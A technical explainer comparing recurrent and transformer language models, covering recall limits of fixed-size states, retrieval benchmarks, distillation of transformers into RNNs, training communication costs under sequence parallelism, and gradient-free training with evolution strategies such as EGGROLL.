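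Li and Merrill found a similar division with made-up texts. The hybrid was better at tracking which of two people had which role, or which object had which property. The transformer was better at closing brackets opened earlier in the text. They conclude that recurrent layers help keep track of what a text is about, while attention helps with copying and matching. They also compared three models of about a billion parameters, one purely recurrent and two with attention. Both models with attention did better than the recurrent one on tokens that repeat earlier text.

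Recurrent models are also weaker at translation, perhaps because it requires going back to particular words of the original. *MesaNet* (2025) compares recurrent models with a transformer on translation from French, German and Romanian into English, after training each on 50 billion tokens. The transformer beat all of them by a fairly large margin, which was widest at a billion parameters. Moonshot's comparison for Kimi Linear used much larger models, but none was purely recurrent.

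### Why a fixed-size state cannot recall everything

A recurrent model's state can hold only a fixed number of bits, so exact recall must fail at some length. The 7.2-billion-parameter model that RWKV released in August 2026 has the same dimensions as the example model: 32 layers, each with 64 heads whose state is a 64 × 64 matrix. Its state therefore contains 8,388,608 numbers, which can hold about 134 million bits at 16 bits each.

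The model's vocabulary has 65,536 (2¹⁶) tokens, so it takes 16 bits to specify one, and each number in the state has room for exactly one token. There are more possible texts of 8,388,609 random tokens than possible states, so at least two of these texts must leave the model in the same state. The model then behaves identically for both, so it must get at least one wrong when asked to repeat the text, whatever its training method or update rule.

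Real text is much more predictable than random tokens. At the 7% compression rate that the leaderboard gives for RWKV's model of this size, a token of four characters takes about 2.2 bits. The limit for ordinary text is therefore about 60 million tokens, far more than the million that Kimi K3 accepts. If capacity were the only problem, recurrent models could recall any prompt that people now give to a transformer.

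In practice, recurrent models use their capacity inefficiently. In the RWKV-7 paper's recall test, a small model that remembered 73% of 256 pairs stored about 0.55 bits in each number of its state. At that rate, the example model would hold about 287,000 random tokens, though the small model was trained only for this task.

Each head can also keep only 64 keys fully separate in its memory, but it writes one value per token, or 100,000 values for a text of 100,000 tokens. The layers can learn to skip unimportant tokens and divide the work, but they have to select what to keep before they process the question.

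### Copying and retrieval tests

RWKV's wiki claims the same quality of answers as transformers but lists tasks that require looking back at earlier text among the disadvantages. To compensate, an early version compared the current position with all earlier ones and raised the scores of the tokens at the best matches, which amounts to a small attention layer at the output. According to the RWKV history page, the developers left this out of the main models "to push the limits of pure RNN model" (RNN stands for recurrent neural network).

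In retrieval tests, a model is usually asked at the end of a long text for a fact hidden in it. The simplest version in the RWKV-7 paper repeats one sentence throughout and inserts a single pass-key. The 1.5-billion-parameter model found the key perfectly in texts of up to 19,600 tokens and began to fail at about 20,600. The 2.9-billion-parameter model did so up to 35,000. This is a respectable result for a model trained on texts of 4,096 tokens, but the test is easy because the repeated filler leaves almost nothing else for the state to hold. After fine-tuning on sequences of 128,000 tokens, the smaller model was reliable up to 29,000 tokens. The larger one was reliable up to 30,000 and degraded at around 50,000, well short of the new training length.

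Harder versions have several keys, and the model must retrieve one of them. RWKV's published results for these tests cover only RWKV-6, which lacks the delta rule. The table compares it with Llama-2-7B, a transformer from 2023. Both models were trained on sequences of at most 4,000 tokens.

| Test (% correct) | RWKV-6 7B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| One key, three versions | 100 / 98.7 / 95 | 97.6 / 100 / 96.8 |
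| Several keys, three versions | 48.3 / 7.7 / 1.3 | 100 / 84.4 / 60 |
| Several values under one key | 80.4 | 94 |
| Several questions at once | 83.7 | 96.7 |
| Following a variable through assignments | 7.5 | 63.1 |

The models perform equally well with a single key. With several similar keys, RWKV-6's score drops to almost zero in the harder versions, as expected of a memory in which similar keys interfere. The last row is more surprising because recurrent models are supposed to be good at following changes, though the theoretical advantage belongs to RWKV-7, not RWKV-6, and the task also requires finding each assignment among distracting text.

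The wiki also reports results on LongBench, which has questions about long documents, summaries and code. RWKV-6 7B beats Llama-2-7B in all six categories, but many of the documents are longer than the 4,000 tokens Llama-2 accepts, so the transformer has to answer from part of the text. RWKV-6 does far worse than ChatGLM3-6B, a transformer that accepts 32,000 tokens, when asked which of 30 English paragraphs a summary describes. ChatGLM3-6B is right 99% of the time, compared with 34.5% for RWKV-6.

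RWKV-7 should do better than RWKV-6 on all these tests because its delta rule was designed to reduce interference between keys, but it isn't clear how much better.

### Larger states, better updates and a second pass

One way to improve recall is to enlarge the state. In the RWKV-7 recall test with 256 pairs, doubling the state from 8,192 to 16,384 numbers raised accuracy from 73% to 95%, and doubling it again raised accuracy to 99%. In a full language model, most ways of enlarging the state take a lot of extra memory and compute, because more heads or longer values need larger matrices.

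Sieberling and colleagues found a way to enlarge the state with few extra parameters. Their layer stores each value under two keys, a normal one and a short second one with E entries. The state becomes a stack of E matrices, and the second key determines how much of the value goes into each. In the earlier example of linear attention, the values (3, 5) and (1, 1) arrived under the same key, and the layer could return only their sum. If their second keys were (1, 0) and (0, 1), the values would go into separate matrices and the layer could return either. With E = 8, the state is eight times as large, but the model has only 1.2% more parameters.

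| Model (about 380 million parameters) | State or cache | Six recall tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | 6.3 MB | 26.2 |
| With second key, E = 2 | 12.6 MB | 28.4 |
| With second key, E = 4 | 25.2 MB | 31.1 |
| With second key, E = 8 | 50.3 MB | 33.1 |
| Transformer | 12.6 MB per 1,000 tokens | 41.6 |

The three older ways of enlarging the state did worse. With a state four times the normal size, they scored between 27.3% and 28.5% and predicted text from books less well than the original model. Two of them needed such large matrices that Sieberling and colleagues had to shrink the feed-forward part to keep the number of parameters the same.

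Each doubling of the state adds two or three points, so this approach has closed less than half of the gap to the transformer. At 1.3 billion parameters the gain was larger, from 36.1% to 44.4%. Enlarging the state also slows training by almost 30% at E = 8. Yet the model with the largest state predicts tokens 16,000 to 64,000 of a book better than the transformer does (a perplexity of 13.74 against 13.92), while using a sixteenth of the memory by the end. Good prediction over long texts evidently doesn't guarantee that a model can find a particular detail.

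RWKV and Moonshot have responded with better update rules, which work well on small artificial tasks. RWKV-7 scored 100% on two recall tasks where a transformer scored 94.1% and 86.8%, and it had the best average over a set of six tasks. But these tasks fit within the state's capacity. In Sieberling and colleagues' experiment, Gated DeltaNet without the delta rule's erasing step scored 26.4% on the recall tasks, within noise of the full version. At 1.3 billion parameters, it scored slightly higher than the full version.

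*MesaNet* computes the state that best fits all the keys and values so far, whereas the delta rule makes one small correction per token. It did better at translation than the other recurrent models in most settings, but worse than the transformer.

A third reply is to change the prompt instead of the model. If the question comes before the document, the layers can keep what is relevant and discard the rest. Supplying the document twice has the same effect, since the state already contains the question on the second pass. This doubles the computation needed to process the prompt, but for the example model, that is still less than a transformer needs once the text exceeds about 49,000 tokens. At 100,000 tokens, a transformer does about three times as much computation as a single recurrent pass. Repeating the document doesn't help with copying all of it, though, and each new question requires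 another pass, whereas a transformer can answer them all from its existing cache.

### Converting trained transformers

Several groups have made recurrent models by converting a transformer that someone else trained. This is possible because a recurrent model can reuse the transformer's feed-forward layers, which hold about two thirds of its parameters by the rule that a transformer has 12 × layers × width² parameters. New sequence-mixing layers replace attention and are trained to imitate the outputs of the original model. This process is called distillation, and the original model is called the teacher.

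In *Attention to Mamba*, Moudgil, Huang and colleagues at Apple (2026) converted Pythia-1B, a transformer with a billion parameters, into a Mamba model without any attention. In earlier work, direct conversion had failed to preserve the transformer's quality, so many developers kept some attention layers. Moudgil and colleagues first trained a linear-attention version of the model to imitate the transformer, then used it to set the starting parameters of the Mamba version. The Mamba model's perplexity was 14.01, about 1% worse than the transformer's 13.86. It also kept most of the transformer's performance on other tasks, but it did worse than the transformer on tasks that depend on recalling details from the prompt.

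The RWKV community has done this with much larger models. In *RADLADS*, Goldstein, Alcaide and colleagues (2025) converted Qwen2.5 models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters into variants of RWKV. The conversions needed 350 to 700 million tokens. The largest cost less than $2,000 and produced QRWKV-72B, whose quality remained close to the original's. QRWKV-72B has five times as many parameters as the largest RWKV model trained from scratch.

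Nearly all the computation behind QRWKV-72B went into training a transformer, Qwen2.5, in a data centre before the conversion began. Qwen2.5 trained on 18 trillion tokens, which takes about 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with 72 billion parameters. The conversion used 700 million tokens, which takes about 3.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or roughly 26,000 times less (the teacher's own predictions add a little). Training a comparable recurrent model from scratch would still require the computation of that first stage.

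Conversion provides evidence that recurrent layers can do most of what attention does, since the converted models would otherwise have lost far more quality than they did. It also lets developers cheaply test recurrent designs at sizes they couldn't afford to pretrain. But it doesn't show whether recurrent layers learn as well as attention over trillions of tokens, because the knowledge in a converted model's feed-forward layers came from a model trained with attention. Recall is the one ability that Moudgil and colleagues found harder to transfer, which is consistent with results from models trained from scratch.

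### From small models to the frontier

Purely recurrent models trained from scratch have kept up with transformers on ordinary text prediction and short benchmarks up to about 13 billion parameters, though the best-controlled evidence only goes up to around 1 billion. Nobody appears to have pretrained a purely recurrent model at close to the scale of Kimi K3, a hybrid that uses 104 billion parameters for each token.

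Large recurrent models are scarce partly because money is limited. Peng and colleagues had at most 96 GPUs for RWKV-7, and they could not always afford one full pass through their data for the largest models in the later series. The scarcity is therefore not evidence that recurrent models fail at larger sizes.

However, recall could become a bigger problem as models grow. RWKV uses heads of size 64 in all its current models, so each layer's state grows in proportion to its width, while its parameters grow with the square of the width. From the 2.9- to the 13.3-billion-parameter model, parameters increase 4.5-fold but the state only threefold, from 5.2 million to 16 million numbers. A developer could choose larger heads or add a second key, but this would slow training. Larger models may also learn to use their state more efficiently, as the 2.9-billion-parameter model's longer reach in the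 pass-key test suggests.

The leaderboard on which RWKV does best uses texts of up to 32,000 characters, or about 8,000 tokens. Coding agents' sessions are many times that length, and one wrong character in a file name can make a command fail. A fair test would give a large, purely recurrent model and a transformer the same training, then compare them on long coding sessions.

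## Does recurrence reduce the data exchanged in training?

Replacing attention with recurrent layers greatly reduces one of the five kinds of training traffic, the data exchanged between chips that each process part of a long text. The other four stay about the same. When every text fits on one chip, the first kind doesn't occur, so switching to recurrence barely changes total traffic.

The table applies this to the example 7-billion-parameter model. The first four rows repeat the earlier estimates for eight chips, and the last row covers one 8,192-token piece of a longer text.

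| Traffic | What determines its size | With attention | With recurrent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients, per copy and update | Number of parameters | 24.5 GB | 24.5 GB |
| Activations within layers | Tokens and width | 34 GB | 34 GB |
| Activations between layers | Tokens and width | 3.8 GB | 3.8 GB |
| Tokens sent to experts | Tokens, width and experts per token | 30 GB | 30 GB |
| Parts of a long text, all layers, forward pass | Tokens (attention) or size of the state (recurrence) | 4.3 GB | 16.8 MB |

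### Four kinds of traffic that stay the same

A recurrent layer has about as many parameters as the attention layer it replaces, so the gradients exchanged in training stay about the same size. RWKV, for example, has a counterpart to each of attention's four large matrices, plus some smaller matrices for quantities such as the decay.

Many developers no longer keep a full copy of the model on every chip. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models with up to 375 billion parameters, describes the usual alternative, in which each chip stores a share of the parameters. The chips collect each layer's parameters just before using them, once in the forward pass and once in the backward pass, and then add up the gradients. With 2 bytes per parameter and 4 per gradient entry, this would double the example model's traffic to 49 GB per chip per update. That figure also depends only on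 the number of parameters.

**Activations within a layer.** Attention heads and recurrent heads both work independently, so each chip can compute some of the heads without sharing their states. The output matrix then combines all the heads, so the chips must add up their partial results for every token. The feed-forward part requires a second sum, whatever kind of layer comes before it. A recurrent model would therefore also have to keep this traffic inside one server, as the K2-Horizon developers do.

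**Activations between layers.** A recurrent layer outputs vectors of the same size as an attention layer, so pipeline parallelism sends the same amount of data with either. Recurrence does allow a different schedule. *StateFlow* (2026) presents a system that sends a long text through the pipeline in chunks and uses the recurrent state to connect them. Chips can then free activation memory earlier, but every token's vector still crosses every boundary between pipeline stages.

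**Tokens sent to experts.** As in Kimi K3, recurrence doesn't change what the router sends to the experts. The K2-Horizon developers keep this traffic inside eight-GPU servers too, and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes another large model whose developers do the same.

### A state instead of keys and values

Suppose several chips share a long text and one of them has a piece of 8,192 tokens. In an attention layer, later tokens need the key and value of every token in that piece. In the example model, that is 2 × 8,192 × 4,096, or about 67 million numbers (134 MB) per layer. A recurrent layer passes on only its state, which has 64 × 64 × 64 = 262,144 numbers (0.52 MB), or 1/256 as much data. If the transformer's heads share keys and values that are 1,024 wide, the attention layer sends about 17 million numbers, which is 64 times as much as the recurrent layer. Doubling the length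 of the piece doubles the keys and values but leaves the state the same size.

The chips don't have to process their pieces in order. In plain linear attention the state is a sum, so each chip can sum its own tokens' contributions, starting from zero, and add the earlier chips' total when it arrives. If the layer has decay, the chip shrinks the incoming state by the total decay over its own piece before adding it.

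The delta rule complicates this because each token also removes part of what the state already holds. Muca Cirone and Salvi (2025), in *ParallelFlow*, give a general form that covers this case:

S_out = S_in P + U

Here S_in is the state that arrives from the earlier text, U is what the piece's own tokens contribute, and P is a transition matrix that describes how the piece changes older content. A chip can compute P and U before it has S_in. With the delta rule, P is a full 64 × 64 matrix for each head, as large as the head's state. Sending P as well as U therefore doubles the traffic to 1.05 MB per layer, still 128 times less than the keys and values.

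### LASP, LASP-2 and ZeCO

Three methods for linear attention differ mainly in how they move the states between chips.

LASP, the method in *Linear Attention Sequence Parallelism*, passes the state along a chain of chips. All chips first compute the interactions within their own pieces in parallel. The first chip then sends its state to the second, which uses that state to complete its output, then updates the state and sends it to the next chip. In the backward pass, the gradients of the states travel the other way. Each chip stores the state it received in the forward pass, so the previous chip doesn't have to send it again.

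With LASP, a model with a billion parameters could train on texts of about 4 million tokens using 128 GPUs, eight times the length earlier methods could handle. The maximum length grew in proportion to the number of GPUs, and the training loss was the same with and without LASP. LASP's weakness is that the chips pass each state along a chain. With 64 chips, a state has to make 63 transfers in the forward pass and another 63 in the backward pass, and the chips at the end have to wait.

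LASP-2 replaces the chain with a single exchange in each direction. All chips compute their local states at the same time and send them to one another, then each chip adds up the states from the pieces before its own. This exchange can run while the chips compute the interactions within their pieces. In *LASP-2*, Sun, Lan and colleagues (2025) tested the method with a billion-parameter model on 64 GPUs. On sequences of about 2 million tokens, it trained 15.2% faster than LASP and 36.6% faster than Ring Attention, a method that passes keys and values around a ring of chips. At about 500,000 tokens, the gains were 7.3% and 17.8%.

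The comparison with Ring Attention overstates the benefit of sending less data. In both the LASP and LASP-2 experiments, the researchers ran the older methods on linear attention without the regrouping that reduces the computation it needs. Ring Attention therefore required more arithmetic as well as sending more data.

LASP-2 also has a cost that grows with the number of chips, because each chip receives every other chip's state. With 64 chips, that is 33 MB per layer for the example model, compared with 0.52 MB in LASP. Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ZeCO*, went back to the chain but cut the state into blocks. A chip updates each block and sends it on as soon as it arrives, so many chips can work on different blocks at once. If one whole state takes time τ to send, the transfers take

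τ + (P − 1)τ / K

for P chips and K blocks. With 64 chips and 63 blocks this is 2τ, while LASP-2 needs about 64τ. The formula leaves out the fixed delay of each message, which limits how small the blocks can usefully be.

On 256 GPUs with a text of 8 million tokens, ZeCO processed over 60% more tokens per second than the best earlier method, and LASP-2's exchange took about four times as long as ZeCO's. Training on a million tokens on 64 GPUs took roughly as long as training on 16,000 tokens on one. Chou and colleagues tested only models with decay and left the matrix transitions of the delta rule for later work.

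Delta-rule models already have their own method, which Moonshot developed for its Kimi models. It resembles LASP-2, but the chips exchange the transition matrices as well as the local states, and must compute both before the main calculation can begin. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *FlashQLA* that this preparation took up 50.8% of the forward pass of a Gated DeltaNet layer with a million tokens on eight GPUs. The layer sends less data than attention would, but needs extra computation to do so.

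FlashQLA, from Alibaba's Qwen team, shortens the preparation by using the fact that most heads forget quickly. In the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 model, decay alone erases nearly everything within 8,000 tokens in about two thirds of the heads. For those heads, a chip can work out the incoming state from the last part of the preceding piece. This made the layer's forward pass up to 4.8 times as fast as with Moonshot's method. Other operations take most of the time in a whole model, so on a single server FlashQLA shortened the processing of a 32,000-token prompt by only about 5%.

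### What remains of the saving in a hybrid

A hybrid's attention layers still have to exchange keys and values, so Sun and colleagues' version of LASP-2 for hybrids sends states only in the recurrent layers. If the example model had 24 recurrent and 8 attention layers, an 8,192-token piece would produce 1.09 GB of traffic, compared with 4.3 GB for attention in every layer. The saving falls from 256-fold to about fourfold, and the eight attention layers account for 99% of the remaining traffic.

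In Kimi K3, the saving depends more on the length of the text because its attention layers (MLA) already store very little per token. The 3.9-fold limit codepointer gives for the cache saving also applies to this traffic. If the chips exchange MLA's compressed vectors, each attention layer sends 9.4 MB for an 8,192-token piece. K3's recurrent layers have 96 heads of size 128, so each sends 6.3 MB for a state and its transition matrices. For pieces shorter than about 5,500 tokens, a recurrent layer would send more data than an MLA layer.

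| Traffic from one piece, all 93 layers | MLA in every layer | Kimi K3's hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| 8,192 tokens | 0.88 GB | 0.66 GB |
| 125,000 tokens (a million tokens on eight chips) | 13.4 GB | 3.9 GB |

Transformers have other ways to reduce this traffic. In the model that *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes, each chip compresses groups of neighbouring keys and values into single entries before exchanging them. *Motif 3* (2026) notes that a sliding-window layer needs only the last few tokens of the preceding piece. With a window of 1,024 tokens, that would be 16.8 MB per layer in the example model, regardless of the text's length. Recurrence is therefore not the only way to keep traffic from growing with the text, although a sliding-window layer does so by ignoring everything before the window.

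### When texts are long enough to split

For most of a language model's training, texts are short enough that they don't need to be split across chips. K2-Horizon's largest model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in unsplit texts of 8,192 tokens. Its developers then lengthened the texts in stages and split them only at 512,000 tokens, across four groups of chips. The stages with split texts made up about 2% of all training steps.

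Other developers start splitting texts at shorter lengths. The A.X K2 team split them into 2 parts at 32,000 tokens and 8 at 128,000. The production runs that *HyDra* (2026) uses for comparison split them into 8 parts at 32,000 tokens and 32 at 256,000. The threshold depends on how much memory each chip has and how the developers divide the rest of the model. K2-Horizon's developers could train their largest model on longer texts without splitting them, partly because tensor parallelism already spread each token's activations over eight GPUs.

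Even when a text is split across GPUs, the gain can be modest. Sun and colleagues trained billion-parameter models on eight GPUs with texts of 16,000 tokens. Purely linear models processed about 8% more tokens per second than a transformer with Ring Attention, and hybrids processed about 5% more. Those gains include savings in computation as well as communication. The benefit should grow with the length of the text, so it matters most for models such as Kimi K3, whose training texts grew from 8,000 to a million tokens.

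Recurrence would save more time on a slow link. At 1 gigabit per second, sending the keys and values of an 8,192-token piece takes 1.1 seconds per layer, while sending the state takes 4 milliseconds. Two distant sites could therefore share a long text much more easily with a recurrent model, but they would still have to combine their gradients after every update, which would take 112 seconds at that speed. DiLoCo wouldn't help here, because chips that process one text together normally need identical parameters.

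There is also little reason to split a text between sites. A site with enough chips to train a full copy of a large model can usually hold a long text as well. If each site works on whole texts, the sequence-mixing layers send nothing over the slow link, whether they use attention or recurrence.

### Two indirect arguments

Recurrence might still reduce traffic indirectly. A recurrent model has no KV cache, so it needs less memory when it generates text, including during reinforcement learning. It might therefore fit on fewer chips, which would exchange less data.

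In ordinary training, most of the memory holds the parameters, the gradient and the two running averages that AdamW keeps for each parameter. If each number takes 4 bytes, the example model needs 112 GB for these before it processes any text. A recurrent model of the same size needs just as much memory for them, and at least as many chips to hold them.

Activations add to that. During training, transformers and recurrent layers both compute keys and values for the whole text and have to keep them for the backward pass. Peng and colleagues reported that RWKV-7's sequence-mixing step stores more than attention does. StateFlow saves memory in recurrent models by releasing activations early, but the saving applies to long texts.

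Using fewer chips would not reduce the gradient traffic much either. Each copy of the example model sends 24.5 GB per update when there are eight copies and 21 GB when there are four. Developers use many chips to finish training sooner, so they would have reason to keep them even if the model fitted on fewer.

The other indirect argument is that if a recurrent model could match a transformer's quality with fewer parameters, its gradient would be smaller. This follows, but the evidence that recurrent models can do so is weak. In controlled comparisons, they do about as well as transformers of the same size on short tasks and worse on recall. Sun and colleagues trained six purely linear models and a transformer on the same 50 billion tokens. Five of the six had a higher loss than the transformer (2.845 to 2.892, against 2.759), and the sixth included sliding-window attention. Those models used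 older update rules, so newer designs may do better.

Even if a recurrent model were clearly better than a transformer of the same size, it would reduce communication only slightly. According to the formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to transformers, a model with a 1% lower loss could match the transformer's quality using about 10% fewer parameters. That would reduce the example model's gradient from 14 GB to 12.6 GB. The smaller model would also do about 10% less computation per token, so with the same batch size, the chips would spend the same share of their time waiting for gradients. Developers can reduce that share by synchronising less often, as in DiLoCo, or by training without gradients, as in evolution strategies.

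## Training recurrent models without gradients

Evolution strategies train a model by making random changes to its parameters, scoring each change, and keeping an average of the changes weighted by score. The method never computes a gradient, so machines that share the work have no gradients to exchange. It dates from the 1960s but was long too slow for large models. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) made it practical for models with billions of parameters with an algorithm called EGGROLL. They tested EGGROLL largely on recurrent models, so it is the best case for linking recurrence with low-communication training.

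### Random changes and scores

An evolution strategy needs a score to raise, such as how well a model predicts a text or how many of its answers are right. At each step it runs N trials. Trial i adds a random change E_i, scaled by a small number σ, to the parameters W and measures the score f_i. The parameters then move by the average of the changes, each weighted by its score:

W ← W + (α/N) Σ f_i E_i

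where α is the learning rate. In practice, Sarkar and colleagues run trials in opposite pairs, +E and −E, and weight each change by the difference between the two scores.

Suppose a model has two parameters, and its score rises by 3 per unit of the first and by 1 per unit of the second. A change of (1, 1) then raises the score by 4, and a change of (1, −1) raises it by 2. Multiplying each change by the rise it produces gives (4, 4) and (2, −2), and their average is (3, 1), which is the gradient. Two directions were enough because the model has two parameters and the directions are perpendicular. With billions of parameters and random directions, the average still points along the gradient in expectation, but any single estimate is very noisy.

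### Low-rank changes

An ordinary evolution strategy draws a new random number for every parameter in every trial. For one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, that is 16.8 million numbers per trial, and a GPU would spend nearly all its time moving them in and out of memory. EGGROLL instead builds each change from two random vectors, E = a b^T, which takes 8,192 numbers. (A more general version adds up r such products, but one was enough in most experiments.) When a layer multiplies a vector x by the changed matrix, the calculation splits in two:

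(W + σ a b^T) x = W x + σ a (b^T x)

Most of the computation is in W x, which uses the same W in every trial, so a GPU can compute it for all trials in one large multiplication. Each trial's remaining work is a dot product and a rescaled vector. According to Sarkar and colleagues, this makes training more than a hundred times as fast as an ordinary evolution strategy with many trials, and up to 91% as fast as running the model without training it. The average of many such changes can be any matrix, so the shortcut doesn't restrict what the model can learn.

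### One number per trial

Several workers, each a chip or a group of chips, can share the trials as follows:

1. All workers start with the same parameters and know one another's random seeds. A seed is a number from which a random-number generator always produces the same sequence.
2. Each worker generates its own changes from its seed, runs its trials and measures the scores.
3. The workers send one another the scores.
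4. Each worker regenerates everyone's changes from the seeds, weights them by the scores and applies the resulting update to its own copy.

All copies of the model stay identical even though the workers never send each other parameters or gradients. In an evolution strategy, each worker can work out the direction of every change by itself, so it only needs the other workers' scores. In data parallelism, a worker's gradient depends on texts that the other workers haven't processed, so they need the whole gradient.

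Sarkar and colleagues compress the scores by having workers report only which trial in each pair did better, or that neither did. Five reports fit into one byte, so the results of 1,048,576 trials take about 105 KB, whatever the size of the model. The table compares this with the example model's traffic under other methods.

| Method | Data per update | Time at 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|
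| Gradients, sent once | 14 GB | 112 s |
| DiLoCo with H = 500, average per step | 28 MB | 0.22 s |
| EGGROLL with 1,048,576 trials | 0.105 MB | 0.0008 s |

The comparison makes EGGROLL look better than it should, because an update based on noisy trials usually improves the model less than one based on a gradient. EGGROLL would send more data in total if it needed more than about 270 times as many updates as DiLoCo needs steps.

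Every worker must also rebuild the update by combining the changes from all N trials, which takes about as much arithmetic as passing N tokens through the model. If each trial covers 100 tokens, a group of 100 workers does as much arithmetic to rebuild updates as to run trials, and adding more workers speeds up training little. Longer trials allow more workers to be added before this happens. Each worker also needs a full copy of the model, so a model too large for one chip still needs fast links between the chips in each worker, as with DiLoCo.

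### Why recurrent models suit the method

More trials make the estimate less noisy, so it helps to run as many as possible at once. All the trials on a GPU share one copy of the parameters, but each needs its own memory for the text so far. In the example model, the recurrent states of 1,024 trials take up 17 GB however long the text is. The KV caches of a transformer with the same shape would take up 537 GB once each text reached 1,000 tokens, or 134 GB if its heads shared keys and values that are 1,024 wide. Sarkar and colleagues say they use RWKV because the memory that a cache would occupy can hold more trials.

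Evolution strategies also remove the main obstacle to training older kinds of recurrent network. There is no backward pass, so the program can discard each activation after using it. The layers also don't need to process tokens in parallel. An LSTM must still process text one token at a time, but its small state leaves enough memory to run thousands of trials at once, which keeps the GPU busy. In *Scaling Recurrent Neural Networks to a Billion Parameters with Zero-Order Optimization*, Chaubard (2025) used a related method that also estimates gradients from random changes. Training converged at least as fast as with the usual backward pass, and up to 19 times as fast, while using far less memory.

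### Pretraining a small integer network

Sarkar and colleagues used this freedom to pretrain a model that would be awkward to train with gradients. Its recurrent layers are nonlinear, like an LSTM's, and all its weights are 8-bit integers from −127 to 127. It has no separate activation functions, so its only nonlinearity comes from clipping and rounding results to fit the 8-bit range. It has 6 layers, a width of 256 and about 4.9 million parameters, roughly 1,400 times fewer than the example model.

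The network learned to predict text one character at a time. Each step used 16 sequences and updated the weights after 100 characters. The network's state carried over to the next step until a document ended. A weight moved up or down by one only if the trials' results pointed strongly enough in one direction. With 1,048,576 trials per step, the network reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte. A transformer with the same number of layers and width, trained with gradients on the same amount of data per step, reached 3.58. The network did much worse with only two trials per step.

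This shows that evolution strategies can pretrain a language model stably, which nobody had clearly established before. It is weak evidence that they can compete with gradient-based training. The transformer was trained with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which lacks the running averages that AdamW keeps and usually works much less well for transformers. Both models were also tiny and poor at the task. A loss of 3.40 bits per byte corresponds to compressing text to 42.5% of its size, while RWKV's 7.2-billion-parameter model compresses the leaderboard's texts to 7%.

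The largest run also took about 180 times as many GPU-hours as the transformer, and the difference in arithmetic was even larger. A million trials on 16 sequences means 65,536 trials per sequence. Each trial is a forward pass, which takes about two operations per parameter per token, while gradient training takes six. The trials therefore need about 22,000 times as much arithmetic as a single gradient on the same text. The gap in GPU-hours was probably smaller because a tiny model with a small batch leaves most of a GPU idle, whereas a million trials fill it, and because GPUs process 8-bit integers quickly. Developers of large models already keep their GPUs busy, so they would gain less from using idle capacity.

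Sarkar and colleagues present the result as a way to use extra computation to improve models when data is scarce. Their other experiments suggest that the largest population would have benefited from more data. As a rule of thumb, they needed at least one sequence for every 4,096 trials to get near the best result. A million trials would therefore need at least 256 sequences, not 16.

### Fine-tuning RWKV-7

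The results are stronger for models already trained with gradients. Sarkar and colleagues compared EGGROLL with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common reinforcement-learning method in which a model answers each question several times and gradients make the better answers more likely. The first task was countdown, which requires combining given numbers to reach a target. After eight hours on one GPU, an RWKV-7 model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 35% of the test problems with EGGROLL and 23% with GRPO.

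EGGROLL generated more than a thousand answers at once on that GPU, while GRPO generated 64. Both methods trained the same recurrent model, so the difference comes from EGGROLL dropping the backward pass and the data stored for it, not from recurrence. EGGROLL also beat GRPO on GSM8K with a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs.

The largest model in these experiments was an RWKV-7 with 14 billion parameters, trained on mathematics problems for 12 hours with 32 GPUs. The table shows its scores with up to 5,000 tokens of reasoning on AIME and HMMT, two American school mathematics competitions.

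| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13% | 30% |
| AIME 2025 | 7% | 33% |
| HMMT 2025 | 11% | 13% |

The tests are small enough that the gain on HMMT could easily be chance. AIME has 30 problems a year, so the gain on AIME 2025 is about eight problems. Sarkar and colleagues also picked the best saved version of the model by its AIME 2024 score, which inflates that score. They have no GRPO result for this model because the extra data that GRPO's optimiser stores did not fit in memory. The experiment shows that EGGROLL can improve a model of this size on modest hardware, but not that it works better than training with gradients.

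### The statistical cost

Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, UNROLLED*, calculated how noisy the method's estimates are. They assumed that the score changes in a straight line over the small distance of a trial. For a matrix with m rows and n columns, the expected squared error of the estimate, relative to the squared length of the true gradient, is

(mn + 1 + 2(m + n + 1)/r) / N

where N is the number of random directions and r the rank of the changes. The error falls as 1/N, but it starts near the number of entries in the matrix, because a random direction says almost nothing about most of them. At a width of 4,096 and rank one, the numerator is about 16.8 million.

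| Directions | Squared error relative to the gradient |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16.8 million |
| 128, as in most of Kaya and Hashemi's fine-tuning runs | 131,000 |
| 524,288, the pairs in the largest pretraining population | 32 |
| 16.8 million | 1 |

The error is inherent in learning from one number per trial, which also keeps the traffic small. Low-rank changes add only 0.098% to the error at this width, and Kaya and Hashemi found no reliable benefit from raising the rank from one to eight. For a whole network, the starting error is about equal to the number of parameters, or 7 billion for the example model.

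Kaya and Hashemi tested the theory on blocks of 256 weights each in a transformer. With 8,192 directions, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient was about 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement. By the formula, the same accuracy on a full 4,096 × 4,096 matrix would take more than 400 million directions.

They also found a way to halve the computation. EGGROLL tests each direction with two opposite trials and subtracts one score from the other, which removes whatever the scores have in common, such as the effect of the questions' difficulty. Their variant, LOO-ROLL (from "leave one out"), instead subtracts the average score of all the other trials from each trial's score, so every trial can test a new direction. With the same number of trials, this reduced the squared error by 49 to 50%.

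Kaya and Hashemi compared LOO-ROLL and EGGROLL in 14 fine-tuning settings. When both had the same running time, LOO-ROLL did significantly better in 11 settings, or in nine after a correction for testing many settings. EGGROLL was not significantly better in any. The table gives some of the scores.

| Model | Test | EGGROLL | LOO-ROLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | GSM8K | 38.1% | 63.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 65.9% | 80.0% |
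| Qwen3-14B | GSM8K | 71.2% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | MATH-500 | 44.7% | 52.8% |

The gains came from making more updates rather than better ones. In the 29 hours of the last comparison, LOO-ROLL completed an average of 523 updates, compared with 200 for EGGROLL. When LOO-ROLL used its savings to test twice as many directions per update, 13 of the 14 differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

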